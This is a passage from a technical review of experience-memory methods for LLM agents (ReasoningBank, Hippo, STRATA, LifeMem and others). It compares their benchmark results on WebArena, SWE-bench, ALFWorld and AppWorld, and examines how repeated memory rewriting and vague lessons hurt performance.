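The first figure is from *cotomi Act* (2026), whose agent also completed 80.4% of the 179 tasks that people attempted in the original study; the people completed 78.2%. The next two are from *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), and the last is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

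GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.2% without memory, more than ten points below the best score on the original tasks, so there were still solvable tasks left for memory to help with when ReasoningBank added 0.2 points. But if about a fifth of the recorded failures are errors by the checker, about eight of the 36 points that GPT-5.6 Sol missed were never available.

On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which covers a wider range of sites, the best agents are coding agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which complete 62.3% of tasks within 50 steps. The best simpler, general-purpose web agent completes 30.3%. The program around the model therefore makes a very large difference on this benchmark too, and any test of memory would have to hold that program constant.

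## Does more experience make the memory better?

In most of the first tests, the agent attempted each task once and learned from that attempt. It could gather more experience by attempting each task several times or by working through more tasks. Extra attempts led to better lessons in some tests, but they also raise scores for an agent without memory. Working through more tasks is riskier, and several memories that helped at first later did harm.

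### Several attempts at the same task

Ouyang and colleagues extended ReasoningBank with memory-aware test-time scaling (MaTTS), which lets it learn from extra attempts or checks on each task. MaTTS has a parallel and a sequential form.

In the parallel form, the agent attempts a task several times, starting over each time with the same retrieved items. The model then compares all the trajectories in one prompt and writes at most five items in total. Suppose that two of five attempts at the first-purchase question open the full order list and the other three stop at the "Recent Orders" table. By comparing them, the model can see that the route changed the answer, which it couldn't learn from a single attempt. The attempts aren't labeled as successes or failures, so the model has to judge which ones went well. If all five make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

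In the sequential form, the agent makes one attempt and then checks it repeatedly. Following the first instruction, it re-examines whether it used the right page elements and whether its reply answers the request. Later instructions begin with "Let's check again." The agent can correct its answer, and the notes it writes while checking become extra material for the lessons.

With several attempts per task, there are three common ways to count success:

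- **Pass@1** is the success rate of one attempt picked at random, so it measures a typical attempt.
- **Best-of-N** counts only the attempt that a language model picks as the best of N. Here the picker is the backbone model, which doesn't know the right answer.
- **Pass@k** is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is the most that any picker could achieve.

The table gives the best-of-five results for the parallel form on the 187 shop tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

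| Memory | One attempt | Best of five | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 42.2% | 3.2 |
| Synapse | 40.6% | 44.4% | 3.8 |
| AWM | 44.4% | 47.6% | 3.2 |
| ReasoningBank, separate lessons from each attempt | 49.7% | 52.4% | 2.7 |
| ReasoningBank with MaTTS | 49.7% | 55.1% | 5.4 |

The sequential form reached 54.5% after five rounds, solving one task fewer than the parallel form. Without memory, repeated checking scored between 37.4% and 40.6%, and it sometimes made the agent worse.

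### Better lessons or more tries?

The gap between 55.1% and 42.2% is larger than the gain from MaTTS, because ReasoningBank was already 10.7 points ahead with one attempt per task. Making five attempts without comparing them raised the score by about three points, whichever memory the agent used and even with none. MaTTS, which compares the attempts, gained 5.4 points, so the comparison seems to add two or three.

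Pass@1 leads to a similar conclusion. With MaTTS, a randomly picked attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time, up from 49.7%. All five attempts at a task use the same memory, so this gain can only come from better lessons from earlier tasks. Picking the best attempt added the other 2.1 points. The better lessons therefore account for about six more successes on the shop tasks, which is close to the variation between runs that Hajimiri and colleagues measured on the same tasks. The evidence is stronger on the full set of 684 tasks, where pass@1 rose by 3.0 points with Flash, 2.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it rose on every site with every model.

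Retrying has more potential than the best-of-five scores suggest. Without memory, the agent solved 52.4% of the shop tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but it scored only 42.2% when its picker chose the attempt. With MaTTS, pass@5 was 62.1%, and the picker missed about 13 of the solved tasks. If a person could tell which attempt had worked, an agent without memory would do better with five attempts than ReasoningBank does with one, but still worse than MaTTS does with its imperfect picker.

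There is also a limit to what retrying can fix. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 92%

The actual figure of 52.4% is far lower because the agent fails many of the same tasks every time. A lesson could help most on those tasks.

The extra attempts use many tokens. At the rate of the first tests, five attempts would use roughly 250,000 tokens of browsing per task. The gains have also not carried over to newer models. In tests by Song and colleagues, ReasoningBank with MaTTS beat a plain agent by at most 1.5 points.

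Song and colleagues propose that any self-improving method should have to beat direct retries with the same feedback. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol without memory eight times per task on four WebArena sites. Single attempts succeeded 64.3% of the time, and the agent solved 73.6% of tasks at least once.

### When a model keeps rewriting its memory

A longer stream produces more lessons, and many memory methods ask a model to keep merging and revising them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how this repeated revision affects the memory. They used ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments), AppWorld, and their own ARC-AGI Stream, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and writes a program that applies it. They generated the puzzles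 from six known families so they could check whether the memory kept the families apart.

The main methods tested were AWM, Dynamic Cheatsheet, and two others that maintain a text of lessons, CLIN and ACE. In most tests the agent saw the whole memory at once. ReasoningBank wasn't tested, and the results apply to it only in part because it never edits an item and shows the agent items from only one past task.

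On ScienceWorld, scores rose until about the 20th memory update and then fell through the 100th, in some cases to below the score without memory. On ALFWorld, a memory built in small batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than one built from the same attempts in a single pass, so the repeated updating caused the gap.

The best-known result comes from 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model repeatedly updated its memory from the correct solutions to the same puzzles, and after ten rounds it solved only about 54% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the detailed results show that this is the share it solved.) Part of the drop comes from choosing puzzles the model had just solved, which guarantees a starting score of 100%. A second run without memory would probably score lower. Ten repeated runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles are a better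 guide, with average scores of 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates, and 38.5% after ten.

Better models don't avoid the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its memory files and tested it on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
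| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

The best of many noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one even if nothing has changed, so part of the fall from the peak is just noise. Comparing the models with and without memory avoids this problem. After 400 updates, two models did worse than they had with no memory, one did no better, and one solved four more puzzles.

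### Why whole attempts held up on WebShop

On WebShop, AWM stored workflows distilled from successful purchases. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 64% of held-out shopping tasks when the workflows came from eight purchases, but only 20% when they came from 128, the same as without memory. The completion rate didn't decline in this way when an agent saw the past attempts themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also compared average scores for how well each purchase matched the request, on a scale of 0 to 100.

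| Model | No memory | AWM | All past attempts | 32 past attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 23 | 47 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 59 | 53 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 32 | 59 | 55 |

The past attempts are condensed logs, but each still links an action to the page where it worked, and later updates cannot change the log. The attempts were also nearly ideal examples, since every one ended in a perfect purchase. An agent that stores its own attempts would have a collection more mixed in quality.

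AWM's workflows show what went wrong. It had eight after one pass through the 128 purchases and 16 after three. The new ones mostly repeated the old ones for particular products, such as shoes or electronics. One of the original eight told the agent to look through further pages when the first results didn't match. This led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

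The harm came from a bad entry that was never removed and from near-duplicates that crowded the prompt, and an append-only memory can fail in both ways. Rewriting was not really the cause, because six of the original eight workflows stayed the same, word for word.

### What the updates do to a lesson

Zhang and colleagues found three ways summarising damages lessons. A model may merge attempts that don't belong together, such as solutions to different families of puzzles. It may drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, so that the lesson interferes with related tasks. And when recent tasks are too similar, it may write lessons that work only for those tasks.

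The second problem appears in ExpeL, which lets a model edit its rules and vote on them. In one run on ALFWorld, the top rule began as specific advice about examining an object under a lamp. After 80 updates it was a general heuristic about choosing simple actions, and after 200 it was "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which any agent would do anyway. The rule had 99 votes by then because its total carried over each time its content changed.

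A memory can also lose most of its content in one step. In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 items into a single ten-step procedure, cutting the memory from about 48,500 characters to 1,960. Qwen3.5-27B completed 37 of 48 tasks before the merge, 24 after it, and 19 with no memory.

To find which part of an update does the most damage, the researchers limited what the model could do while it processed the same puzzles in the same order. These are GPT-5.4's scores after 400 updates, one puzzle at a time.

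| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Edit existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved examples, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Letting the model edit its lessons did the most harm, while letting it delete them helped. Hiding the old lessons also helped, presumably because a flawed lesson no longer influenced the next one. But this benefit disappeared when the model processed eight puzzles at a time, and the hidden memory grew until it no longer fit in the prompt. Even with the best set of lessons, the model scored lower than with the solved examples, so it lost some information when it first wrote the lessons.

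### Hippo: comparing attempts and replacing lessons

Song and colleagues designed their memory method, Hippo, to address the same problems. It makes eight attempts per task and changes its memory only by adding and deleting entries.

For each task, Hippo works as follows:

1. **Choosing a lesson.** An embedding search finds the five nearest lessons, and a language model picks one that fits or none.
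2. **Making attempts.** The agent tries the task eight times, in separate copies of the site and with the same lesson.
3. **Judging.** A judge labels each attempt a failure, a genuine success, or a fluke, meaning that the answer was accepted but the reasoning doesn't support it.
4. **Reflecting.** For each failure or fluke, the model writes at most one short reflection. The instructions forbid rules such as "never use X" on the evidence of one attempt and ask for something to verify instead.
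5. **Comparing.** The model reads the full record of each genuine success and the reflections on the rest, and writes one lesson with its conditions of use. If all eight attempts were genuine successes, it skips this step.
6. **Updating.** The model compares the new lesson with similar stored ones. It discards a duplicate, and if two lessons conflict, it writes a new entry that states when each piece of advice applies and deletes the old one.

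In the fifth step, the model draws different lessons depending on how many attempts succeeded. If most did, it turns the errors in the failed attempts into cautions. If only a few did, it looks for the decisions that set those attempts apart. An even split should yield both a strategy and a pitfall, and eight failures should yield a summary of what went wrong.

For example, a task in the store's admin panel asks which customer has completed the most orders. In some attempts, the agent added up the order counts in a general report, and in others it listed only the orders marked "Complete". The reflections included recommendations for both methods, so the stored lesson is to use the filtered list for questions about order status and the general report only when every status counts. On the next task, which asks for the customer with the second-most completed orders, the agent succeeded in all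 eight attempts with memory and in two of eight without it.

### What Hippo gained and where the gain came from

Hippo raised the success rate on WebArena's 764 single-site tasks with all four models, and by similar amounts on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | WebArena: no memory | WebArena: Hippo | SWE-bench: no memory | SWE-bench: Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 72.9% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
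| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 42.5% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 43.6% | 68.8% | 76.5% |

Song and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method, using GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Full Hippo | 72.9% |
| Reflections only, without the comparison | 66.5% |
| Comparison without written reflections | 68.7% |
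| A separate summary of each attempt, append-only | 61.3% |
| Comparison, append-only | 70.1% |
| Comparison, with free rewriting of old lessons | 54.6% |

Comparing attempts helped most, raising the score by 8.8 points over summarizing them separately. Adding the ability to delete raised it by only 2.8 more. With free rewriting, the agent scored almost ten points lower than with no memory, which agrees with the puzzle results and extends them to real web tasks.

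Mixed results also produced the most useful lessons. When all eight attempts at the earlier task had failed, the lesson raised the success rate on later tasks by 3.3 points. The gain was 13.0 points when most attempts had failed, 23.0 when most had succeeded, and 55.8 when the split was even, though only 24 tasks used a lesson from an even split. Some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, since a group of tasks that the agent always fails may be too hard for any lesson to help or may have a faulty checker.

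### The feedback Hippo received

On WebArena, Hippo's judge gets the official verdict and the reference answer. The agent gets neither, and the model that writes the lessons gets only the judge's labels and explanations. But an explanation can reveal what the checker requires.

In one task, the agent had to find how much a customer spent on food in March 2023, and all eight attempts failed. The judge, which had access to the expected total, explained that the agent should have included a share of the shipping cost, and the lesson included this explanation. On a later question about home decoration, every attempt without memory answered $260.69, while every attempt with the lesson answered $265.69, which the checker accepted. An agent without access to reference answers would have had little reason to add the $5, and a user might reasonably have expected either figure.

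Reference answers can also mislead. In an earlier version, the model that wrote lessons could see them directly. After a task whose expected answer was "N/A", it advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed a certain number of stars, and three related tasks then failed in all eight attempts. The same tasks succeeded every time after the researchers hid the answers from the model and stopped counting flukes as successes.

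The SWE-bench results are better evidence for Hippo's design because the judge had no verdicts or reference solutions there, and the gains were still 7 to 8 points. Nobody has tested Hippo on WebArena without official feedback, so its gain for an ordinary user's web agent is unknown.

Hippo updates the memory only after all eight attempts at a task have finished, so no task could benefit from its own earlier attempts. Later tasks from the same template could, and Song and colleagues ran the tasks in ID order, where variations of a template often follow one another. In a sample of 752 tasks, the memory held a lesson from the same template for 363. Hippo picked one of these lessons 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple nearest match.

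Hippo reportedly raises the cost of eight attempts at a task by 12%, from $1.93 to $2.17. A single attempt without Hippo would cost about $0.24, so learning with Hippo costs roughly nine times as much.

Hippo also doesn't clearly pass the researchers' own test of beating direct retries. On the four sites where they measured retries, Hippo succeeded in 71.8% of its attempts on average, while the plain agent solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight tries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and the share of tasks that Hippo solved at least once is missing.

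### An append-only memory over 400 tasks

Song and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a long stream of software tasks. At intervals they froze the memory and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks in the stream and on 50 tasks it had never seen. AWM and ReasoningBank, which only add entries, helped at first, but later the agent did worse with them than without memory on both sets.

| After 400 tasks | First 50 tasks | 50 unseen tasks | Stored entries |
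|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 62% | 60% | 270 (AWM), 665 (ReasoningBank) |
| Hippo, append-only | 72% | 66% | |
| Hippo | 86% | 82% | 83 |

The ability to delete and replace lessons added 14 to 16 points here, far more than the 2.8 points it added on WebArena. But the result comes from one sequence of coding tasks, with 50 tasks in each test set, so it doesn't show that web agents follow the same curve.

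Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowd out useful old ones and that the agent keeps retrieving misleading lessons. Crowding doesn't easily explain ReasoningBank's decline on the first 50 tasks, because the nearest stored request for a repeated task should be the task's own, however large the bank grows. The decline would be easier to explain if this test retrieved several past tasks at once.

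### When to consolidate

Zhang and colleagues found that waiting for more evidence before each update reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% after 400 updates when it had to update its lessons after every puzzle. With 32 puzzles per update it scored 59.0%, still well below the 76.6% it reached with the solved examples.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, sort past attempts into groups before writing any lessons. When a new attempt arrives, a model compares it with the four most similar ones and either adds it to one of their groups or starts a new group. A group splits when it has more than 50 attempts and they are too varied. To measure variety, the method scales each attempt's embedding to a length of 1 and takes the length of the average:

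R = | (1/n) × Σ xᵢ |

R is 1 when all the embeddings are identical and smaller when they point in different directions. The method splits a large group if R is below 0.95, then writes one skill in words for each group. The agent sees that skill together with similar past attempts from the same environment.

LifeMem built its memory from about 12,500 training tasks in ten environments, including Mind2Web and WebShop. With GPT-4o-mini, the average score was 28.8 without memory, 41.9 with ExpeL, and 44.1 with LifeMem. But on the web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.1 without memory and 34.1 with LifeMem, and the other memory methods lowered its score by about as much.

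The order of the training tasks also mattered. Qiu and colleagues compared a stream that grouped similar tasks with a shuffled one. They also tried a shuffled stream in which the program waited until it had five attempts of the same type before adding them all at once.

| Task order | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks together | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| Shuffled | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Shuffled, added in groups of five | 41.6 | 46.7 |

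Waiting for five similar attempts recovered 45% of the loss with one model and 65% with the other. A web agent could easily do this by delaying its lessons, though the first few tasks of each type would then get no help.

*Auto-Dreamer* also delays consolidation, and it trains a model specifically to do it. After each task, a writer adds entries without looking at the existing ones. Every few tasks, the trained model takes the newest entries and any older ones that the agent has recently retrieved. It can reread the attempts they came from, and it writes a new set to replace them all. Anything it leaves out of the new set is lost, but entries it didn't take stay unchanged.

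The training uses reinforcement learning. For a new set of entries S, the reward is

r = U(S) + α × (U(S) − average U(S with some entries removed))

where U is how well an agent performs with those entries and α sets the weight of the second term. That term rewards entries whose removal hurts performance. A duplicate earns nothing, because its twin still does the work, and a harmful entry lowers the reward.

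The model was trained only on ScienceWorld, where the agent completed 41.1% of tasks. That was seven points more than with the best other memory, which was twelve times as large. Without further training, the model also outperformed the other memories on ALFWorld (60.2%) and WebArena (52.3%).

This need not contradict the finding that rewriting is harmful, because the methods differ. This model returns to the original attempts instead of summarising its own summaries, uses evidence from several tasks at a time, and has learned from the results of its earlier rewrites. The methods that decayed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues mostly relied on a general-purpose model following a prompt.

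## What should be stored?

Auto-Dreamer's model can reread the original attempts when it rewrites its lessons, so the agent has to keep those attempts. Researchers disagree about what else a memory should hold. Ouyang and colleagues favour general strategies, because advice such as "check that the list is complete" can help on a site the agent has never visited. Others argue that a concrete procedure helps more because the agent can carry it out directly, which also makes a wrong procedure more harmful. The agent could also keep only the raw attempts and interpret them when a new task requires it.

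### Advice and workflows on the same web tasks

Four studies tested both ReasoningBank, which stores advice, and AWM, which stores workflows, on WebArena. The table shows how much higher ReasoningBank's success rate was than AWM's.

| Study | Setting | ReasoningBank's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | three models, one run each | 4.7 to 6.3 |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, three task orders | 0.7 to 2.2 |
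| Hajimiri and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 0 |
| Hajimiri and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | −2.4 |
| Song and colleagues | four models | 0.4 to 2.7 |

In tests by Song and colleagues, ReasoningBank did better than AWM in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and site, and worse in three. But in these tests ReasoningBank also compared several attempts at each task, which AWM doesn't do.

Most of these comparisons change more than the form of the record. ReasoningBank learns from failures as well as successes, and AWM normally puts all of a site's workflows in the prompt. In the cleanest comparison, Ouyang and colleagues stored only successes and used the same search for both methods. ReasoningBank then led by only four tasks on the shop, which is within the usual variation between runs.

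Advice may transfer to new domains better than workflows do, since ReasoningBank raised the share of correct steps on Mind2Web's cross-domain set and workflows lowered it. So advice has a small edge over workflows on web tasks, but neither helps a strong agent much.

### An opposite procedure in ScienceWorld

*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that procedures are stronger than abstract reasoning items but more dangerous, because a similarity search can return a procedure for the opposite goal. "Heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies" share most of their words, and an agent that follows the wrong one does the opposite of what the user wanted.

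The main example is Hermes, an open-source agent program with its own persistent memory. An agent without memory solved a group of ScienceWorld tasks about finding a living thing. Hermes retrieved a procedure for a goal that looked similar but was the opposite, followed it, and scored −100 with one model and −80 with the other.

Zhu and colleagues ran eight methods on four benchmarks, three times each, shuffling the tasks between runs. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first three columns are success rates, and the last is an average score.

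| Memory | AppWorld, 168 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld, 23 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 34.4% | 84.0% | 80.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 72.8% | 40.3% | 94.6% | 90.4 |
| Hermes | 35.8% | 29.9% | 89.6% | 55.8 |
| STRATA | 78.4% | 45.6% | 98.6% | 96.7 |

The results support the claim that memories like ReasoningBank's are safer than concrete ones, but not that they are weaker. ReasoningBank beat Hermes on every benchmark with both models, and Zhu and colleagues didn't run AWM, their other example of a concrete memory. Hermes is a complete agent program, so its memory may not be the reason it completed only about half as many AppWorld tasks as the plain agent. Running Hermes with its memory switched off would test this.

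STRATA's own results are better evidence for concrete procedures, because it stores them and adds safeguards. Its memory has three layers, with single skills or pieces of code at the bottom, workflows in the middle, and general frameworks for families of similar workflows at the top. A failed attempt never becomes a workflow and can only add a warning to an existing one. To compare a request with a record, the program computes

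s = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × goal + 0.30 × tags + 0.05 × words

Here, *content* and *goal* are cosine similarities between embeddings, *tags* is the overlap between labels for the application, operation and object, and *words* is the overlap in wording. If no record scores at least 0.35, the agent gets no memory.

STRATA also links records whose operations are opposites, but only for two pairs, heating/cooling and creating/deleting. When the agent retrieves one record, it also gets the linked one, with a warning not to confuse them. Removing these links lowered the ScienceWorld score from 96.7 to 78.7, slightly below the score without memory. With only 23 tasks, this drop is about the same as two tasks falling from 100 to −100. Neither pair obviously applies to finding a living thing, so it isn't clear how the links fix the original trap.

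On WebArena, removing the links lowered STRATA's score by only 1.8 points, presumably because few web tasks have a close opposite. Removing the tags lowered it by 9.9 points, leaving STRATA barely ahead of the agent without memory. For a web agent, storing the operation and kind of object a record applies to seems more useful than storing warnings about opposites. STRATA led ReasoningBank on WebArena by 5.3 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but by only 0.4 with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

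ReasoningBank itself gained 5.9 points on WebArena with Pro and 8.2 with Flash, far more than in the other 2026 re-tests. The agents without memory scored low (24.7% with Flash), so the large gains fit the idea that lessons make up for a weak harness.

### Storing the conditions for use

A record can also include the conditions for using it. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *COUNTERMEM* on code, database queries, mathematical proofs and logic problems, but not on websites. When an action fails, their program returns to the state before the action and tries up to four small changes. If a change improves the result, the program stores the original action, the corrected action, the evidence and the conditions for using the correction.

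For example, a query for people aged at least 18 might wrongly use `age > 18`, which leaves out anyone who is exactly 18. The stored correction is `age >= 18`, with the condition that the request includes the boundary. The correction would be wrong for a similar later request for people "strictly above 18".

On these look-alike tasks, Pu and colleagues' memory made the outcome worse in 11.8% of cases, compared with 27.6% for ReasoningBank. When they removed the conditions from the records, the rate rose to 34.2%. So most of the protection came from the field specifying when to use the advice. ReasoningBank's items have no such field, although some later versions of its prompts require the description to include this information.

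Testing the corrections also mattered. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the full method raised the average score by 18.5 points for one agent design and 8.2 for another. Storing untested suggestions raised it by only 5.2 and 2.1 points, respectively. A web agent can rarely run such tests because it can't, for example, return a real shop to its earlier state after placing an order. It could still store conditions, which don't need testing.

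### Lessons replaced with meaningless symbols

All of this assumes that agents act on what their lessons say. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, checked by altering the memory and watching whether success changed. They altered distilled lessons in four ways:

- **Empty:** keep the sentence that introduces the lessons and delete the lessons.
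- **Corrupt:** replace some of the words with error markers.
- **Irrelevant:** insert unrelated statements, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."
- **Filler:** replace the text with strings of symbols such as `$$$ ###`.

They ran ReasoningBank this way on four WebArena sites (the shop, the admin panel, the forum and the map), first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen models. Removing the lessons and their introduction lowered Flash's success rate on all four sites. But replacing the real lessons with corrupted lessons, irrelevant statements or symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better with the replacements.

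Zhao and colleagues found that agents relied much more on whole past attempts than on distilled lessons. On ALFWorld, a team of agents using the Qwen3-235B model completed 78.4% of tasks with its normal memory. Replacing its example attempts with irrelevant ones lowered this to 47.8%, while replacing its distilled lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%.

The agent may benefit from having a memory section in its prompt, whatever the section contains. ReasoningBank instructs the agent to discuss each item at every step, which makes it reason for longer. If so, some of the gain over a plain agent comes from the extra reasoning and not from past experience. A fairer baseline would be an agent with the same prompt but placeholder text instead of lessons.

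But the agent may still use its lessons even if success rates are equal, because real lessons could help it on some tasks and mislead it on as many others, while symbols do neither. Zhao and colleagues found tasks that the agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and they sorted the failures into distraction from the goal, reliance on wrong assumptions, and jumping to conclusions. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the site, so the agent must have paid some attention to those lessons. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the agent's actions on each task with real lessons and with symbols.

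Some of these failures may have been misjudged. In one published case, a customer asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with memory followed an item that advised against opening an order when the total was already visible. It reported $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022 and was judged to have failed. The agent without memory reported $365.42 for a different order and was judged to have succeeded, but another example in the same paper dates that order to May 2023, so the accepted answer was for the wrong year. The verdicts are in prose, which suggests that an LLM judge wrote them. If the same judge produced the success rates, its errors could also hide a real difference between lessons and symbols.

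Specific content can change what an agent does. In Hippo's tests, a lesson about including part of the shipping cost changed the agent's answer in every attempt at a later task. When Pu and colleagues gave their agents tested corrections meant for other situations, the gains of 18.5 and 8.2 points became losses of about one point. The symbols test is therefore better evidence against vague lessons than against lessons in general. Zhao and colleagues also name vagueness as a cause, and they suggest task-specific lessons that the agent can act on. ReasoningBank's instruction to leave out websites and literal text is nearly the opposite.

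### Keeping the attempts and searching them later

A general lesson also omits facts about the site. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a memory preserves them. It has 451 questions that someone with experience of WebArena's shop, admin panel and forum and the business software ServiceNow should be able to answer. They cover page layouts, the effects of actions, routines, recurring problems, and assumptions that hold on other sites but not on these. The memory system reads 100 or about 500 attempts by web agents on these sites, selects material for each question, and passes it to a small model that answers.

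One of their systems keeps three separate pools of records:

- **Page details:** the text and image of a page, with the actions just before and after.
- **Events:** descriptions of how an action changed the site.
- **Notes:** routines and hints, similar to reasoning items and workflows.

Wu and colleagues removed each pool in turn. Another of their systems stores whole attempts as files, and a coding agent searches them when a question arrives.

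| What the memory held | Correct answers, 100 attempts | Correct answers, about 500 attempts | Seconds per question, about 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pools | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26 |
| No page details | 42.3% | 33.5% | 17 |
| No events | 55.6% | 48.4% | 19 |
| No notes | 57.9% | 49.9% | 21 |
| Whole attempts as files | 74.9% | 70.1% | 140 |

Page details mattered most. With 100 attempts, removing the notes made almost no difference, but with 500 it lowered performance by seven points. Notes seem to become more useful as the history grows, perhaps because finding the right page among thousands gets harder.

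The test's design favours specific details over general advice. Wu and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong without the history, which removes most of the questions that general advice could answer. They also measured question answering rather than task completion. An agent may know where a button is and still fail the task, and it can often find the button by looking at the page.

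The file-based system's lead also comes partly from the difference between models. Its coding agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini with a high reasoning setting, while a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, searched the pools. Still, the results show that raw attempts contain a lot of information that summaries lose, and that a capable model can find it given over two minutes per question.

Evidence from completed tasks is more mixed. Whole attempts worked better than workflows on WebShop, where every stored purchase was perfect. In Ouyang and colleagues' WebArena tests, adding the most similar past attempt to the prompt gained less than two points. Li and colleagues got better results when a model first rewrote the attempt for the new task. Raw attempts seem worth keeping as source material, but less useful as text for the agent to read directly.

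### Tips from inefficient successes

ReasoningBank asks why an attempt worked or why it failed, so it has no prompt for an attempt that succeeded wastefully. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, sort their lessons, which they call tips, by what happened during the attempt:

- **Strategy tips** come from clean successes. An example is to check the cart, the address and the payment method before starting to check out.
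- **Recovery tips** come from errors that the agent fixed. If a checkout fails because there is no payment method, the agent should add one before trying again.
- **Optimization tips** come from successes that took more work than necessary. To empty a cart, the agent should call the function that empties it instead of removing the items one by one.

Each tip also lists concrete steps and a trigger, which states when to use the tip. Some tips include an example of what not to do. A tip is therefore somewhere between a reasoning item and a workflow.

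The tests used AppWorld, where the agent controls apps by writing code, so they involved no web pages. With GPT-4.1, an agent without memory completed 69.6% of 168 tasks that were not used to write the tips. With tips, it completed up to 73.8%, or seven more tasks. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually three variations on one request, and counts a scenario as complete only if the agent completes every variation. The best version of the method raised the share of completed scenarios from 50.0% to 64.3%, or from 28 to 36. Most of that gain came from the hardest scenarios, where the agent completed 10 of 21 instead of four.

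How the program chose the tips also mattered. One version used only tips from the three most similar past tasks, and its agent completed five fewer tasks than the agent without memory. The results come from single runs. Fang and colleagues didn't test the types of tip separately, so it is unknown whether tips from inefficient successes add anything beyond the other two types.

### How much advice a model can use

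In a later study from the same group at IBM, *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) looked at how many lessons to give an agent. They had each model write one to three lessons after every training task in AppWorld, then merge only the lessons that meant the same thing. They call the results guidelines, and each has a support count, the number of separate lessons it came from. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons, which became 191 guidelines, and 144 of those had a support count of one.

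The table gives the share of the 168 test tasks completed (164 for Gemma-4-31B), with the number of guidelines in brackets.

| Model | No memory | All its guidelines | A smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% (199) | 55.4% (about 29) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% (87) | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% (191) | 82.7% (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% (72) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | not tested | 94.6% (12) |
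| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% (207) | |

DeepSeek did better the more guidelines it had. In the first version of the method, a model condensed its lessons into 12 rules, which kept less than a third of the gain. Most of the value was in lessons that came up only once, which summaries tend to drop. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with about 29 guidelines, made up of the best-supported ones and a few chosen for the task.

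Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, but the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. gpt-oss-120b completed only about seven fewer tasks with all its guidelines than with the smaller set, and the researchers treat differences of fewer than five as noise. They also compared the settings on the test tasks, which favours whichever setting happened to do well. Gemma had a much higher starting score than gpt-oss-120b but gained almost nothing from memory, so the starting score alone doesn't predict how much advice a model can use.

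Each model also wrote its own guidelines. The weak model might do worse with 199 guidelines because it can't handle that much advice, or because many of the ones it wrote were poor and selection removed them. Giving both models the same guidelines would distinguish between these explanations.

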